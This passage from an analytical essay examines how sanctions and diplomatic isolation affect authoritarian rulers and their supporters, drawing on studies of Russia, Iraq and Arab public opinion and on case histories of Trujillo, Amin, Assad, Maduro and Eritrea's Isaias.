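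Ahn and Ludema identified 374 "strategic" firms by combining lists the Russian government had published of companies it considered vital to national security, the economy or the financial system. Of these firms, 40 were under sanctions. Their estimates imply that sanctioned strategic firms lost 1 percent of their revenue, while other sanctioned firms lost about 27 percent. The strategic firms' assets fell by an estimated 32 percent, compared with 51 percent for the others, and their workforce fell by 20 percent, compared with 35 percent.

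Ahn and Ludema explain this shielding with a model of bargaining between a government and a firm's owners. If the government needs the firm's products badly enough, it can credibly threaten to nationalise the firm, so the owners must accept its terms. The government takes all the profit, but it also has to cover any losses to keep the firm running. When sanctions raise the firm's costs, the state's payments rise by the same amount, so the owners are no worse off.

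They estimate that the Russian government spent at least $13 billion replacing revenue lost by 40 strategic firms, an average of about $325 million each. They inferred this from the firms' accounts rather than by tracing payments. The revenue estimate is also imprecise because there are so few firms, and is compatible with anything from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of nearly a third.

The losses also depended on how a firm came under sanctions. Companies linked to a blacklisted businessperson lost about 35 percent of their revenue and 55 percent of their assets, while companies blacklisted by name showed no significant loss of either. Ahn and Ludema suspect that foreign banks and suppliers avoided whole industries, which would have hurt the comparison firms as well. But many of the blacklisted companies made weapons or worked in finance, so state protection may be part of the explanation.

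Few people on the sanctions lists had a business to lose. Ahn and Ludema could link only 24 of the 128 people on the American list to a company, and only six of the 149 on the European one.

Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the average target. Using data on about 600,000 firms in Russia, she found that sanctioned firms ended up with 38 percent more capital relative to unsanctioned ones between 2014 and 2020. An earlier version, Nigmatulina (2022), also reported a 21 percent gain in revenue. Sanctioned firms received more government contracts and more credit, and state-owned ones received more subsidies.

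Nigmatulina attributes the disagreement mainly to where the firms were based. Ahn and Ludema's data include companies outside Russia owned by sanctioned Russians, and foreign governments froze the assets of some of these companies. Her data cover only firms based in Russia, where the state could help them. Her study also spans four more years, so the state had more time to help.

If she is right, a ruler can do little to protect what supporters own abroad. He can give a loyal businessman a contract at home but can't unfreeze his company in Cyprus. A sender that wants to hurt the inner circle would then do best to target its members' foreign assets, though the ruler could still compensate them at home.

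The 38 percent gain is relative to unsanctioned firms, so it does not necessarily mean that sanctioned firms grew. If a sanctioned firm's capital stayed at 100 while its unsanctioned rivals' capital fell from 100 to about 72, the relative gain would still be 38 percent. The rivals could shrink because the state and the banks had moved money away from them. Nigmatulina mentions a later study that found the same pattern among large firms and attributed part of it to banks' commercial incentives. She thinks government support matters more, since the state dominates Russian banking.

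Either way, protecting the sanctioned firms left other Russians worse off. The firms already had more capital than they could use efficiently, and protection gave them more. Nigmatulina calculates that this lowered Russia's productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by 0.33 percent. In an economy of about $1.6 trillion, that is roughly $5 billion a year.

Ahn, who then worked at the US State Department, and Ludema see an advantage for the sender when a ruler protects sanctioned firms. Former senior American officials told them that Washington had deliberately targeted firms that the Russian government could and would protect. The government could not spend the money it used to protect those firms on anything else. This helps the sender if it wants to reduce the ruler's resources, but protection defeats the purpose if the sender wants to turn the firms' owners against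 the ruler.

### Import bans since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought far wider sanctions. Yet Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) report in *The Economics of Sanctions* that official Russian statistics show only a moderate contraction, and they judge the effect on the economy to be mixed. However, national totals can't show who bore the losses.

In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) traced Russia's losses from sanctions through customs records, company accounts, railway shipments and government contracts. Western countries had banned exports that made up 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. After the war began, imports of the banned goods from the countries that banned them fell by 62 percent relative to other imports, a figure later revised to 55 percent. Imports of the same goods from countries such as China and Turkey rose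 by nearly 150 percent, and almost all of the increase came from goods made elsewhere and shipped through those countries. This offset about half of the loss, leaving total imports of the banned goods down by 27 percent.

Firms that had relied on those imports lost about 14 percent of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20 percent. They didn't recover in 2023. The state had used contracts to compensate the firms sanctioned from 2014 to 2020, but it didn't do the same for these firms. Their chance of winning a government contract in a given year fell by 2.4 percentage points, and the total value of the contracts they won fell by 31 percent.

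The Russian state may have been able to afford to shield a short list of firms but not much of the economy, but the two groups also differed in their ties to the state. Senders had chosen the earlier targets largely for their closeness to it, while the later firms were affected because they had bought machine parts from countries that then restricted them. Putin may never have had a political reason to rescue these later firms. Some of them may also have lost contracts simply because they could no longer make what the government wanted.

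Weapons were the exception. Egorov and colleagues find that sanctions didn't reduce imports of the critical components used directly in weapons, because friendly countries supplied more of them. Russia's arms makers kept getting foreign parts while many of its other manufacturers went short.

### Smuggling

Smuggling can be more useful to a ruler than a subsidy. An embargo creates a gap between a good's price inside the country and its price outside, and anyone who can move goods across the border keeps part of the difference. A ruler who controls the border decides who can do this, and so can reward supporters without paying them from the treasury.

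Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq used illicit oil sales to shield its supporters from sanctions. From late 1996 the UN allowed it to export oil under the embargo, but the proceeds went into a UN-controlled account and were meant for needs such as food and medicine. Iraq also earned more than $11 billion from illicit sales between 1990 and 2003, with neighbours such as Jordan, Turkey and Syria among the buyers. That averages about $850 million a year, which was small for a country of more than 20 million people but would have been enough to pay 100,000 of them $8,500 a year each. The embargo impoverished most Iraqis but still left Hussein with enough money to keep a much smaller group loyal.

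Smuggling also makes budget data less reliable. When a government's recorded trade taxes fall, it may still be collecting part of the lost money unofficially. A study of its published accounts would then overstate the drop in what it could give supporters.

*International Sanctions and Corruption* (Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch, 2025) found that sanctions had no systematic effect on corruption in autocracies, using data from 1971 to 2019 that included sanctions against 125 countries. This is evidence against the idea that sanctions routinely push dictatorships deeper into corruption, for instance by letting officials sell protection to smugglers. But it offers little evidence on whether rulers use smuggling to reward supporters, because the study relies on experts' ratings of how corrupt a government is. If a ruler used to hand out construction contracts and now hands out smuggling permits,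 the experts may see no change. The rating also has little room to rise where officials already steal freely.

Smuggling makes a ruler dependent on people abroad in new ways. Iraq needed neighbours willing to buy its oil, and Russia needs traders in third countries to forward machine parts. A foreign government can close a crossing or raise its price, and the ruler can't order it not to.

### Supporters and suppliers

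A ruler shields people from sanctions because of what they might do if they were left unprotected. If machines took over a general's work, the ruler would have less reason to make up the general's losses and could keep the money. In Davis's model this would mean a lower α, the weight the ruler gives the elite. If α were zero, the elite would bear the whole cost of targeted sanctions.

If a ruler no longer needed the people that sanctions target, it would be harder to tell whether the sanctions were working. When targets lose revenue and assets in firm-level data, sanctions seem to be reaching the right people. Under such a ruler, these losses would be just as large or larger, because nobody would be compensating the targets, but they would put less pressure on the ruler.

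In Ahn and Ludema's model, the government protects strategic firms because it needs what they make, whether or not their owners are loyal. A ruler with automated police would still need power stations, spare parts and computer chips, and would have to cover the extra costs that sanctions imposed on the suppliers. Automation could therefore save the ruler the cost of shielding officers but raise the cost of protecting the factories and importers that keep the machines working.

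## Diplomatic isolation and its effects on public support and protest

A ruler can make up an officer's lost salary or a company's lost revenue, but foreign recognition is harder to replace because only other governments can grant it. The effect of losing it depends largely on whether people inside the country protest against the ruler, rally to the ruler's defence or take no notice.

### What isolation takes from a ruler

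Diplomatic recognition can determine who has legal control of a state's bank accounts, embassies and companies abroad. When two people claim to be president, a foreign bank or court usually follows its own government's view of which one represents the state. The recognised claimant can then use the money, appoint company directors and send ambassadors.

Other forms of isolation mostly reduce a ruler's influence and status. A government expelled from a regional organisation loses its vote there, and sometimes the loans or trade terms that come with membership. A ruler whom foreign leaders refuse to visit has fewer chances to bargain in person or to appear on television as their equal.

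The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Diplomatic sanctions* describes how diplomatic sanctions might restrain an abusive ruler. The ruler may read them as a warning of harsher penalties, or they may damage the ruler's standing at home and help bring about a change of leader. The warning fails if the ruler is sure that those imposing the sanctions will go no further. The damage at home depends on whether citizens and officials care what those imposing them think.

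### Venezuela's two presidents

On 23 January 2019, Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's opposition-controlled National Assembly, declared himself interim president before a large crowd in Caracas. He argued that the presidency was vacant because Nicolás Maduro's re-election the year before was illegitimate. The United States recognised Guaidó the same day, and more than 50 governments eventually did so. Russia, China and Cuba continued to deal with Maduro.

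Foreign recognition of Guaidó cut Maduro off from Venezuelan assets abroad without requiring anyone in Caracas to change sides. The United States gave Guaidó's representatives authority over Venezuelan government accounts in American banks, and a board chosen by the opposition took over Citgo, the Venezuelan state's refining company in the United States. Both Guaidó and Maduro claimed nearly $2 billion in Venezuelan gold held at the Bank of England, and the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Britain had recognised Guaidó as president.

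Inside Venezuela, recognition changed much less. Maduro kept control of the ministries, the police and the oil fields, and the army's commanders stayed loyal to him. His government kept the country's seat at the United Nations. The Organization of American States accepted Guaidó's envoy, but Maduro had given notice two years earlier that Venezuela would leave the organization. At the end of 2022, with Maduro still in office, opposition legislators voted to dissolve the interim government.

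Guaidó's foreign backers hoped that recognition would convince the commanders that Maduro was going to lose power. But a commander who defects alone will probably go to prison, so each one has to guess what the others will do. Suppose that each of 100 commanders will defect only if he expects at least 30 others to, and that recognition raises the number he expects by 15. If they expected 15 defections before recognition, they now expect 30 and all defect, but if they expected only five, they now expect 20 and none do. Recognition could therefore look worthless in one country and decisive in another, even if it raised expectations equally in both.

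The effect of recognition can't be separated from the effect of sanctions in the Venezuelan case, because five days after recognising Guaidó, the United States imposed sanctions on the state oil company, the government's main source of foreign currency. Foreign pressure also did not start the unrest, since Venezuelans were already protesting daily over corruption, economic failure and repression before the United States imposed any sanctions (Peksen 2022, *International Sanctions against Violent Actors*).

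### What the sender gives up

Maduro broke off relations with the United States in response to the recognition of Guaidó, and the last American diplomats left Caracas in March 2019. Tara Maller argues in *Diplomacy Derailed* (2010) that governments tend to overlook the drawbacks of such ruptures. In her view, a government that isolates a regime loses intelligence about it, a means of communicating with it and some influence over it, and isolation may even make economic sanctions less effective. Supporters of isolation see it as a way to delegitimise a regime with few drawbacks, and regard talks as appeasement.

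To put pressure on an inner circle, a sender needs to know who belongs to it, what they own and which of them are unhappy. This is especially hard to learn about a personalist regime, where a person's title may be a poor guide to their influence. The sender also has to tell the ruler what would end the sanctions, and the ruler has to believe it. Chaitkin argues that senders need to keep dialogue open even when they least want to talk, because otherwise they have no credible way to end the sanctions.

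RealClearWorld's *America Must Talk to Its Enemies* (2009) cites Iran, where the United States has had no embassy since 1980. After the disputed presidential election of June 2009, Washington had no Farsi-speaking diplomats in Tehran who could travel, talk to Iranians and report what they heard. It also had no ambassador who could question Iranian leaders in person or intervene in a crisis.

However, a government that closes its embassy can still get information from satellites, intercepted messages, exiles and friendly countries' diplomats. It can send envoys when it wants something badly enough. American officials flew to Caracas to meet Maduro in March 2022, while Washington still recognised Guaidó. Embassy staff can also give their government a misleading picture if they mostly meet people the ruler has approved. Maller shows that isolation has drawbacks, but whether they outweigh its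 benefits depends on how much isolation hurts the ruler.

### Few studies of isolation alone

Very little research separately measures the harm from diplomatic isolation. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum looked for studies of diplomatic sanctions and found five that met its criteria. One concerned mass atrocities, and four concerned related outcomes such as civilian killings, human rights violations and the return of armed conflict. Their results were mixed, and the museum found no condition for success supported by at least two findings. Its review was about preventing atrocities, so it doesn't show whether isolated rulers lose office sooner.

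In her doctoral research, Maller examined whether diplomatic sanctions make a target more or less likely to comply with American demands. *Diplomatic Sanctions as a U.S. Foreign Policy Tool* (Maller, 2010) describes a theory in which sanctions work better when the sender keeps its diplomatic ties, because the sender then has better information and can communicate more easily.

This theory is hard to test. Governments rarely use isolation alone, and, as with economic sanctions, they don't choose its targets at random. If they close embassies mainly where they have little hope of agreement, they will win fewer concessions there even if having an embassy makes no difference. Governments also withdraw ambassadors for reasons unrelated to pressure, such as misconduct or danger to staff, and researchers who code the data carelessly would count these withdrawals as failed attempts at persuasion.

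Most evidence on how citizens react to foreign disapproval comes from economic sanctions, which express disapproval but also cause hardship. Citizens may be reacting to either.

### Rallying behind the ruler

Foreign pressure can increase public support for a government, which political scientists call "rallying round the flag". In *Claims to legitimacy count*, Grauvogel and Von Soest (2014) used a global dataset on sanctions from 1990 to 2011 to study why so many authoritarian regimes survived long campaigns of sanctions by the European Union, the United States or the UN. They found that sanctions strengthen authoritarian rule when the regime can make them part of its claim to legitimacy. This happens where the regime already has a strong claim and the country has few economic and social ties to those imposing the sanctions.

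A regime's claim to legitimacy is its stated reason for having the right to rule, such as having led a war of independence. A ruler who claims to be defending the nation against foreign domination can cite sanctions as proof of the threat. This is harder when people have ties to the country imposing the sanctions, because those who trade with its companies or have relatives there have other sources of information and more to lose from a quarrel.

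Grauvogel and von Soest used fuzzy-set analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions. The researcher scores how fully each case belongs to a category, from 0 to 1. A regime that scores 0.8 for a strong claim to legitimacy and 0.7 for weak ties to the sender gets the lower score, 0.7, for the combination. If *x* is a case's score for the combination and *y* its score for the outcome, the usual test of whether the combination is enough to produce the outcome is

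consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*.

Suppose three regimes score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 for the combination and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for persistence under sanctions. The lower score for each regime is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.4. Dividing this by 1.5, the sum of the combination scores, gives a consistency of 0.93, which means the combination almost always goes with persistence in these cases.

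This method suits a theory in which a legitimacy claim matters only when ties to the sender are weak, but it doesn't estimate how much sanctions prolong a regime's survival. If nearly all the regimes in a sample persist, many combinations of conditions will look consistent with persistence, including irrelevant ones. The findings are therefore better evidence of where rallies are likely than of how much they help a ruler.

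Surveys measure public opinion more directly, and they do not always find that sanctions rally support for the government. *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* reports two surveys in Russia that gave some respondents information about sanctions. The information did not increase support for the Russian government, and some groups supported it less. It also reduced support for those who imposed the sanctions. Respondents reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions, the annexation of Crimea, than to the sanctions themselves. A ruler who becomes more popular after being sanctioned may therefore owe it to the policy that provoked the sanctions.

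In an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, RezaeeDaryakenari blames the failure of popular uprisings in Iran largely on brutal repression. But he also finds that under sanctions, political elites and activists, including critics of the regime, tended to rally round the flag instead of supporting grassroots protests. In a doctoral dissertation, Liou found that information about sanctions made people in targeted countries less sympathetic to antigovernment protests, partly because they saw those imposing the sanctions as a threat. This helps a ruler even without making the ruler more popular, because protesters need other people to join them.

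### Support for democracy in Arab countries

Senders often justify pressure on dictators as support for democracy, and this may turn people against democracy itself. Researchers tested this idea with Arab Barometer surveys from 2010 to 2019, which asked people to rate how suitable democracy was for their country from 1 to 10. The data covered four survey rounds and 42 country-round combinations. The researchers compared countries under "democratic sanctions", which are economic sanctions intended to promote democracy or human rights, with countries not under them. They used multilevel models, which separate differences between people in the same country from differences between countries.

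In one of the better-fitting models, support for democracy was about 2.5 points lower under democratic sanctions. But falling support could also lead to sanctions, if a government exploits it to tighten its grip. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which should be linked to public opinion only through its effect on the chance of sanctions. They chose how often a government voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly, since Washington is less likely to sanction governments that share its interests. They predicted sanctions from these votes, then added the part the votes didn't explain to the model of public opinion as a correction. With the correction, estimated support for democracy was 2.2 to 3.6 points lower under democratic sanctions.

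The larger estimates are hard to believe. A drop of 3.5 points is nearly 40 percent of the scale's range, yet before any adjustment, average support was only slightly lower in the sanctioned countries. The evidence under sanctions comes from just four countries: Egypt, Lebanon, Libya and Yemen. Libya and Yemen both fell into civil war during the period, which could convince people that their country wasn't ready for democracy regardless of what foreigners did. The instrument is also open to doubt, because a government that opposes Washington at the UN may well broadcast anti-Western propaganda at home, which would affect opinion even without sanctions.

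Other results fit the researchers' explanation better. In most of their models, sanctions with other aims were associated with more support for democracy, though this result did not include the correction for reverse causation. The backlash was also stronger where schools and media promoted patriotism more heavily. Governments did not seem to increase this promotion once sanctions began. Patriotic content stayed about the same in Egypt and Lebanon and declined in Libya and Yemen. The rulers who benefit from the backlash may be those whose schools had already taught patriotism for years.

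A Libyan could conclude that democracy had failed and still want new rulers, so turning against democracy does not necessarily mean supporting a dictator. But the finding is still discouraging for a sender that hopes to replace a personalist ruler with an elected government.

### Threats that encourage protest

Foreign pressure can also embolden people who already oppose the ruler. Grauvogel, Licht and von Soest argued in 2017 that potential protesters see a threat of sanctions as a sign that powerful governments share their view and may support them. This would explain why protests sometimes begin before sanctions have done any economic harm. The researchers counted protests month by month in countries facing sanctions, and supported the statistics with a study of Zimbabwe. They found that threats increased protest but imposing sanctions did not.

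According to the course notes *Sanctions Consequences*, once sanctions begin, the government can appeal to nationalism and shift both the blame and the costs onto others. People struggling to buy food may also have less time to organise. Peksen argues that the signal of support for protesters matters most when the sender wants to destabilise a regime or promote human rights. In a dispute over tariffs, protesters have no reason to think the sender is on their side.

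*Sanctions Consequences* also questions the method. If a sender makes a threat on 30 October and does nothing more in November, the study apparently doesn't count November's protests as a response to the threat. Including both threats and imposed sanctions in the same model would also be a problem, because threats often lead to sanctions. In many countries that were threatened but not sanctioned, the ruler will have given way, so comparing these countries with ones that received no threat could confuse the effect of the threat with the effect of the concession. Senders also tend to issue threats after a ruler has attacked protesters, as in Venezuela, so some of the protest that follows a threat would have happened anyway.

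Even if a threat does prompt protests, they may achieve little in a dictatorship. Allen (2008) found in *The Domestic Political Costs of Economic Sanctions* that sanctions may increase antigovernment activity, depending on the target's political system. In autocracies, political violence was less likely when sanctions were in place. Allen concludes that the political costs needed to change an autocrat's behaviour must come from abroad.

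This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding on threats. Allen's result for autocracies concerns political violence, and a country can have more peaceful marches and fewer riots at the same time. People may also stay quiet out of fear. Tan (2025), in *The causal effect of economic sanctions on political stability*, studied 9,230 country-years between 1949 and 2022 and found that sanctions made targets less stable, but less so in autocracies than in democracies. Tan attributes the difference to repression and to the harsher consequences that citizens of autocracies face for opposing the government.

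The most encouraging evidence for senders concerns existing opposition movements. *Pressures From Home and Abroad* finds that sanctions make nonviolent campaigns more likely to succeed, especially when several senders take part or the sanctions are costly. It argues that foreign support draws more citizens into a campaign and encourages members of the ruling group to defect. To benefit from defections, a campaign needs people within the regime who are willing to leave it.

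### An audience at home

Foreign pressure can rally some people behind the ruler while signalling support to others in the same country. A student who already wants the ruler gone may take a foreign threat as a promise of support, while a factory worker takes it as an insult to the nation. The effect on the ruler depends on which group is larger, which is better organised and whether the security forces will act against the ruler's opponents. Von Soest notes that authoritarian governments control public debate more tightly, so a ruler has some influence over which message most people hear.

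Diplomatic isolation can weaken a ruler's political support only if people at home whose opinion matters to the ruler notice it. Officers must wonder whether the ruler will lose power, or citizens must be able to turn their anger into strikes, protests or votes. A ruler with automated enforcement would have less reason to worry about either group. State television could still celebrate foreign visits, but losing them would pose little danger to the ruler if nobody who noticed could act on it.

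American banks and British courts decided who could use the property that Maduro lost in 2019, so the loss did not depend on such an audience. The banks and courts would have had the same power over a ruler whose police were machines.

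## Case histories: whose refusal brought sanctioned rulers down

Maduro lost control of those foreign assets in 2019 but stayed in office for almost seven more years. His presidency ended in January 2026, when American soldiers seized him in Caracas.

To judge whether sanctions contributed to a fall like his, it helps to know who acted against the ruler or stopped obeying him, and why. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, Idi Amin of Uganda and Bashar al-Assad of Syria also fell after foreign governments or companies cut them off. Isaias Afwerki of Eritrea has outlasted several rounds of sanctions. Each of these five rulers lost something different to sanctions, and each faced other pressures at the same time.

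### Trujillo: sugar money and a small conspiracy

Early in January 1961, a member of the Dominican underground asked an American consular officer for four hand grenades to use against Trujillo that weekend. Henry Dearborn, who headed the consulate, reported in *Telegram From the Consulate General in the Dominican Republic* (1961) that the officer refused. Dearborn thought an ambush was much more likely than a month earlier.

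Trujillo had ruled for 30 years by then and had been under sanctions since August 1960. That month the members of the Organization of American States voted to break diplomatic relations with him and to stop selling him arms. The United States already had an arms embargo, so President Dwight Eisenhower turned to sugar. American buyers bought sugar from abroad under fixed quotas, usually at more than the world price. In July Washington had given the Dominican Republic 322,000 tons of Cuba's cancelled quota, and Eisenhower now asked Congress for permission to take it back, according to Time's *Trying to Topple Trujillo*. The law still obliged the United States to buy around 200,000 extra tons early in 1961, but the State Department's *Memorandum from the Secretary of State to the President* shows that officials planned to pay only the world price.

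This cost Trujillo little by his standards. In February 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told President John F. Kennedy that the extra Dominican quota for April to December would be about 466,000 tons. At the American price, that sugar would earn $22.6 million more than on the world market. Trujillo owned some 60 percent of the country's sugar properties. If the premium was divided in proportion to ownership, he stood to lose about $13.6 million, less than 3 percent of a personal fortune that Rusk put at around $500 million. Trujillo's son Ramfis reportedly wondered what the excitement was about, since they had never had that money before.

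Rusk also told Kennedy that Trujillo would presumably stay in power as long as the armed forces supported him, and that there was no convincing sign of large-scale defection among officers. The army never deserted him. On 30 May 1961 a group of officers and politicians assassinated him with help from US intelligence, according to EBSCO's *Dominican Dictator Rafael Trujillo Is Assassinated*. Ramfis then ruled until November. Dearborn had explained in March that whenever a conspiracy grew large, Trujillo's police discovered it and tortured its members. The groups that survived were too small to defeat the army, so the plotters preferred assassination to an uprising.

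It is hard to find a link between the lost sugar money and the killing. Rusk mentioned a few dissatisfied officers but didn't connect their dissatisfaction with pay. He blamed the country's economic troubles mainly on Trujillo's military and propaganda spending and on how much Trujillo took for himself. In February a close adviser hinted that something worried Trujillo more than sugar, and well-informed dissidents guessed it was disloyalty at home.

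Diplomatic pressure may have mattered more. Dearborn thought that well-publicised American action would convince even doubtful dissidents that Washington wanted the dictatorship to end. However, Kross recounts in a history of the plots that the CIA also shipped arms and ammunition to Trujillo's opponents. Plotters who expected American weapons already knew, without any public action, that Washington opposed him.

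Sanctions may have had more influence on what happened next. Ramfis resigned as head of the armed forces on 14 November and slipped away on his yacht three nights later. Two of Trujillo's brothers left on 20 November. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume XII, American Republics* records that American officials then resumed talks with the remaining government about ending sanctions and holding elections.

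### Amin: a coffee boycott and a war

By 1977 Uganda earned more than 90 percent of its foreign exchange from coffee, so a boycott looked unusually powerful. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Uganda* (1978) records two senators' estimates of American purchases in 1977. Frank Church put them at about $245 million. Mark Hatfield put them at $200 million out of total sales of $600 million, and said in June 1978 that coffee companies had already voluntarily cut off about $150 million of those purchases. By his figures, the boycott threatened a quarter of Uganda's coffee income.

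The actual loss was probably much smaller. The State Department opposed an official embargo, arguing that other countries would buy the coffee instead. Church had noticed that some American companies planned to keep buying it to sell outside the United States. A government that can find new buyers loses only the discount it needs to attract them. If Amin had sold $150 million of coffee at 10 percent below the usual price, the boycott would have cost him $15 million, or 2.5 percent of his coffee sales.

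He also had ways round it. A converted Boeing 707 and a Hercules transport plane flew raw coffee from Entebbe to the West and returned with goods, according to Daily Monitor's *Illicit coffee trade saves Amin’s government from collapse*. Meanwhile, Amin was losing coffee income to smugglers, some of whom carried it across Lake Victoria, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Coffee smugglers filter funds away from Uganda*. If he ran short of money in 1978, he had caused much of the shortage himself. Asiimwe (2012) argues in *From monopoly marketing to coffee magendo* that the regime's reckless and extractive policies had worsened the failures of the state coffee monopoly.

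Congress nevertheless imposed an embargo on trade with Uganda on 10 October 1978. Amin had ordered his troops into Tanzania at the start of that month. The EastAfrican's *Dar’s Amin ouster* (2023) recounts how the Tanzanian army and Ugandan rebel groups then drove him from power on 11 April 1979. By then the embargo had been in force for six months, and Uganda had been at war throughout.

The embargo came too late to explain why Amin attacked Tanzania. The companies' boycott came early enough to have contributed. For example, a shortage of money could have made his soldiers restless, and he could have attacked to keep them busy. The shortage could also have left them worse equipped to resist the counter-attack. Both possibilities are hard to test, partly because historians have given the war little attention, as Roberts (2014) notes in *The Uganda–Tanzania War, the Fall of Idi Amin*. A simpler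 explanation of his fall is that he attacked a neighbour whose army was willing to advance all the way to his capital. Hatfield himself had told the committee that he couldn't guarantee a boycott would overthrow Amin.

### Assad: soldiers on $40 a month

On 27 November 2024 a Syrian army officer called Farhan al-Khouli, a 23-year-old conscript near the city of Idlib, warned him that a rebel convoy was coming and ordered him to fight. Khouli switched his phone to airplane mode, changed into civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and left. When he looked back, he saw the soldiers behind him throwing away their weapons too. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* draws on his story and about a dozen other sources. Aleppo fell two days later and Hama on 5 December, and on 8 December Assad fled to Russia.

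Assad's fall is the clearest of the five cases in which a ruler's enforcers stopped obeying. Low pay was one reason. A conscript named Khouli earned 500,000 Syrian pounds a month, worth about $40, and sometimes spent all of it on food because others plundered the army's rations before they reached him. The army had drafted him for 18 months and then kept him indefinitely. His post should have had nine soldiers but had three, because some of the others had bribed officers to let them stay away.

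Sanctions helped to make that pay worth so little. Aron Lund, a researcher on Syria, told Reuters that American sanctions and a fall in foreign aid had kept the economy in crisis, and that everyone became poorer except the oligarchs and elites around Assad. The government roughly doubled military salaries in 2021, but prices more than doubled that year, so soldiers were no better off, and the currency kept falling afterwards. Middle East Forum's *Assad's Army* dates a cut in rations to 2020, when new American sanctions under the Caesar Act began to hurt. From then on, three soldiers had to share one loaf of bread a day.

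But Assad could probably have paid his soldiers more. The army had about 130,000 personnel in 2020, and giving each another $40 a month would have cost roughly $62 million a year. Saddam Hussein's illicit oil sales had averaged more than ten times that under a much harsher embargo. The extra money might not have reached the soldiers, since officers were already collecting the salaries of men they had sent home. Assad seems to have shielded his rich supporters and neglected the people who would have to fight for him. The New Arab reported that he promised conscripts a raise in the last days of the war, but they were already leaving.

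The army collapsed after losing much of its support from abroad. Low pay doesn't explain the timing, because soldiers had been poor and angry for years while the front lines stayed where they were. Iranian advisers and their militia allies had run much of the army's operational command. Many of the Iranians left in the spring of 2024 after Israeli air strikes on Damascus, and most of Hezbollah's fighters left in October for the war in Lebanon. When the rebels attacked Aleppo, some Syrian units received no clear plan and had to work out their own. Russia still bombed the rebels, but there were no effective ground forces to take advantage of the strikes.

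Assad's generals gave up as well as his conscripts. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, asks why senior commanders stopped trying to form new defensive lines while they still had loyal units near the capital. He suggests they may have concluded that Assad could no longer obtain military or financial help from abroad. In his account, officers in Egypt and Libya in 2011 and in Algeria and Sudan in 2019 made a similar judgement about whether their president could still bring in foreign support or protect them from foreign sanctions. Sanctions might therefore influence a general even if his own salary is safe. In Syria, though, Sayigh attributes the loss of foreign help to the wars in Ukraine and Lebanon and to the weakening of Iran.

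Other researchers place more of the blame on the regime itself. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* cites a manpower shortage caused by internal reforms, corruption and desertion, and Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, argues that the intelligence services had broken up the army from within. These explanations are compatible with a role for sanctions. Assad's soldiers had neither a decent income nor strong allies fighting beside them. Decent pay might have kept them in place at least for a while, even without Iranian advisers, and strong allies might have persuaded hungry soldiers to stay.

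### Maduro: defections, then a raid

The United States had imposed sanctions on members of Maduro's government since 2014, and the European Union since 2017. His inner circle lost members in those years. *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov, 2026) cites the defections of Hugo Carvajal, who had run military intelligence for ten years, and Víctor Vargas, one of the country's most influential bankers. Maduro also removed senior commanders so often that one expert interviewed for the paper compared the top posts to musical chairs. Another said the regime put everyone on the sanctions lists under surveillance.

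Targeted sanctions are supposed to cause divisions like these. But Maduro had other reasons to distrust his officers, including several coup attempts, and Wong and colleagues accept that sanctions were only one of several influences. The defectors left one at a time, and Maduro replaced them. When mass protests followed the disputed election of July 2024, repression again kept him in office.

He also gave his officers good reasons to stay. Venezuela has as many as 2,000 generals and admirals, more than twice as many as the United States, according to Reuters' *Maduro is out but his top allies still hold power in Venezuela* (2026). Serving and retired officers control food distribution, raw materials and the state oil company, and commanders close to the leadership hold posts along major smuggling routes. Sanctions on the oil company left less to share, but the industry had been declining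 long before Washington imposed them in 2019. Output fell from 3.5 million barrels a day in 1999 to 1.1 million by the time of Maduro's capture, a drop that SigmaLive's *Maduro captured, Trump claims control as Rodríguez steps in* blames on nationalisations and poor management.

Foreign soldiers eventually removed Maduro. CFR's *A Guide to Maduro’s Capture and Venezuela’s Uncertain Future* (2026) describes how, on 3 January 2026, American forces used 150 aircraft to strike targets in Caracas while Delta Force soldiers and CIA operatives captured him and his wife. The attack killed 32 Cuban officers. Two days later, Maduro pleaded not guilty to drug and weapons charges in New York.

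Most of the people around Maduro stayed in power. On the day of the raid his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, appeared on state television with her brother Jorge, who led the National Assembly, and with the interior and defence ministers. She became acting president. By July she had made more than 50 appointments to ministries and other government posts, according to Runrun.es' *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026), so the government changed, but under one of Maduro's allies. She promised elections in late October without setting a date, as MercoPress reported in *I am the right person* (2026). Unlike most personalist regimes, Maduro's has so far outlasted his presidency.

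Sanctions could still have helped the raid if they had led insiders to betray Maduro. Wong and colleagues mention reports that some of his political leadership may have done so before his capture, though a bribe or fear of an invasion could explain that equally well. A lawyer told Reuters that around a dozen former officials and serving generals had offered the United States intelligence in return for immunity, but they did so after the capture, when they had just seen what American forces could do.

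Washington has found the sanctions useful in dealing with the people who remained. Within days of the raid, it was easing them selectively so that Venezuelan oil could reach world markets. In October it lifted its sanctions on Jorge Rodríguez, who had been listed since 2018 as a member of Maduro's inner circle, according to La Nación's *EE.UU. levanta las sanciones contra Jorge Rodríguez, presidente de la Asamblea Nacional* (2026). The sanctions had not turned him against Maduro, but they may have given him a reason to cooperate after Maduro was gone.

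### Isaias: a mutiny that failed

Isaias has ruled Eritrea since 1991, and Human Rights Watch describes all power there as concentrated in his hands. Between 2009 and 2018, the UN froze the assets of listed Eritreans and banned them from travelling. In November 2021 the United States sanctioned the army and the ruling party over Eritrea's part in the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. It also listed the state-owned Red Sea Trading Corporation and Hagos Ghebrehiwet, a key financial official.

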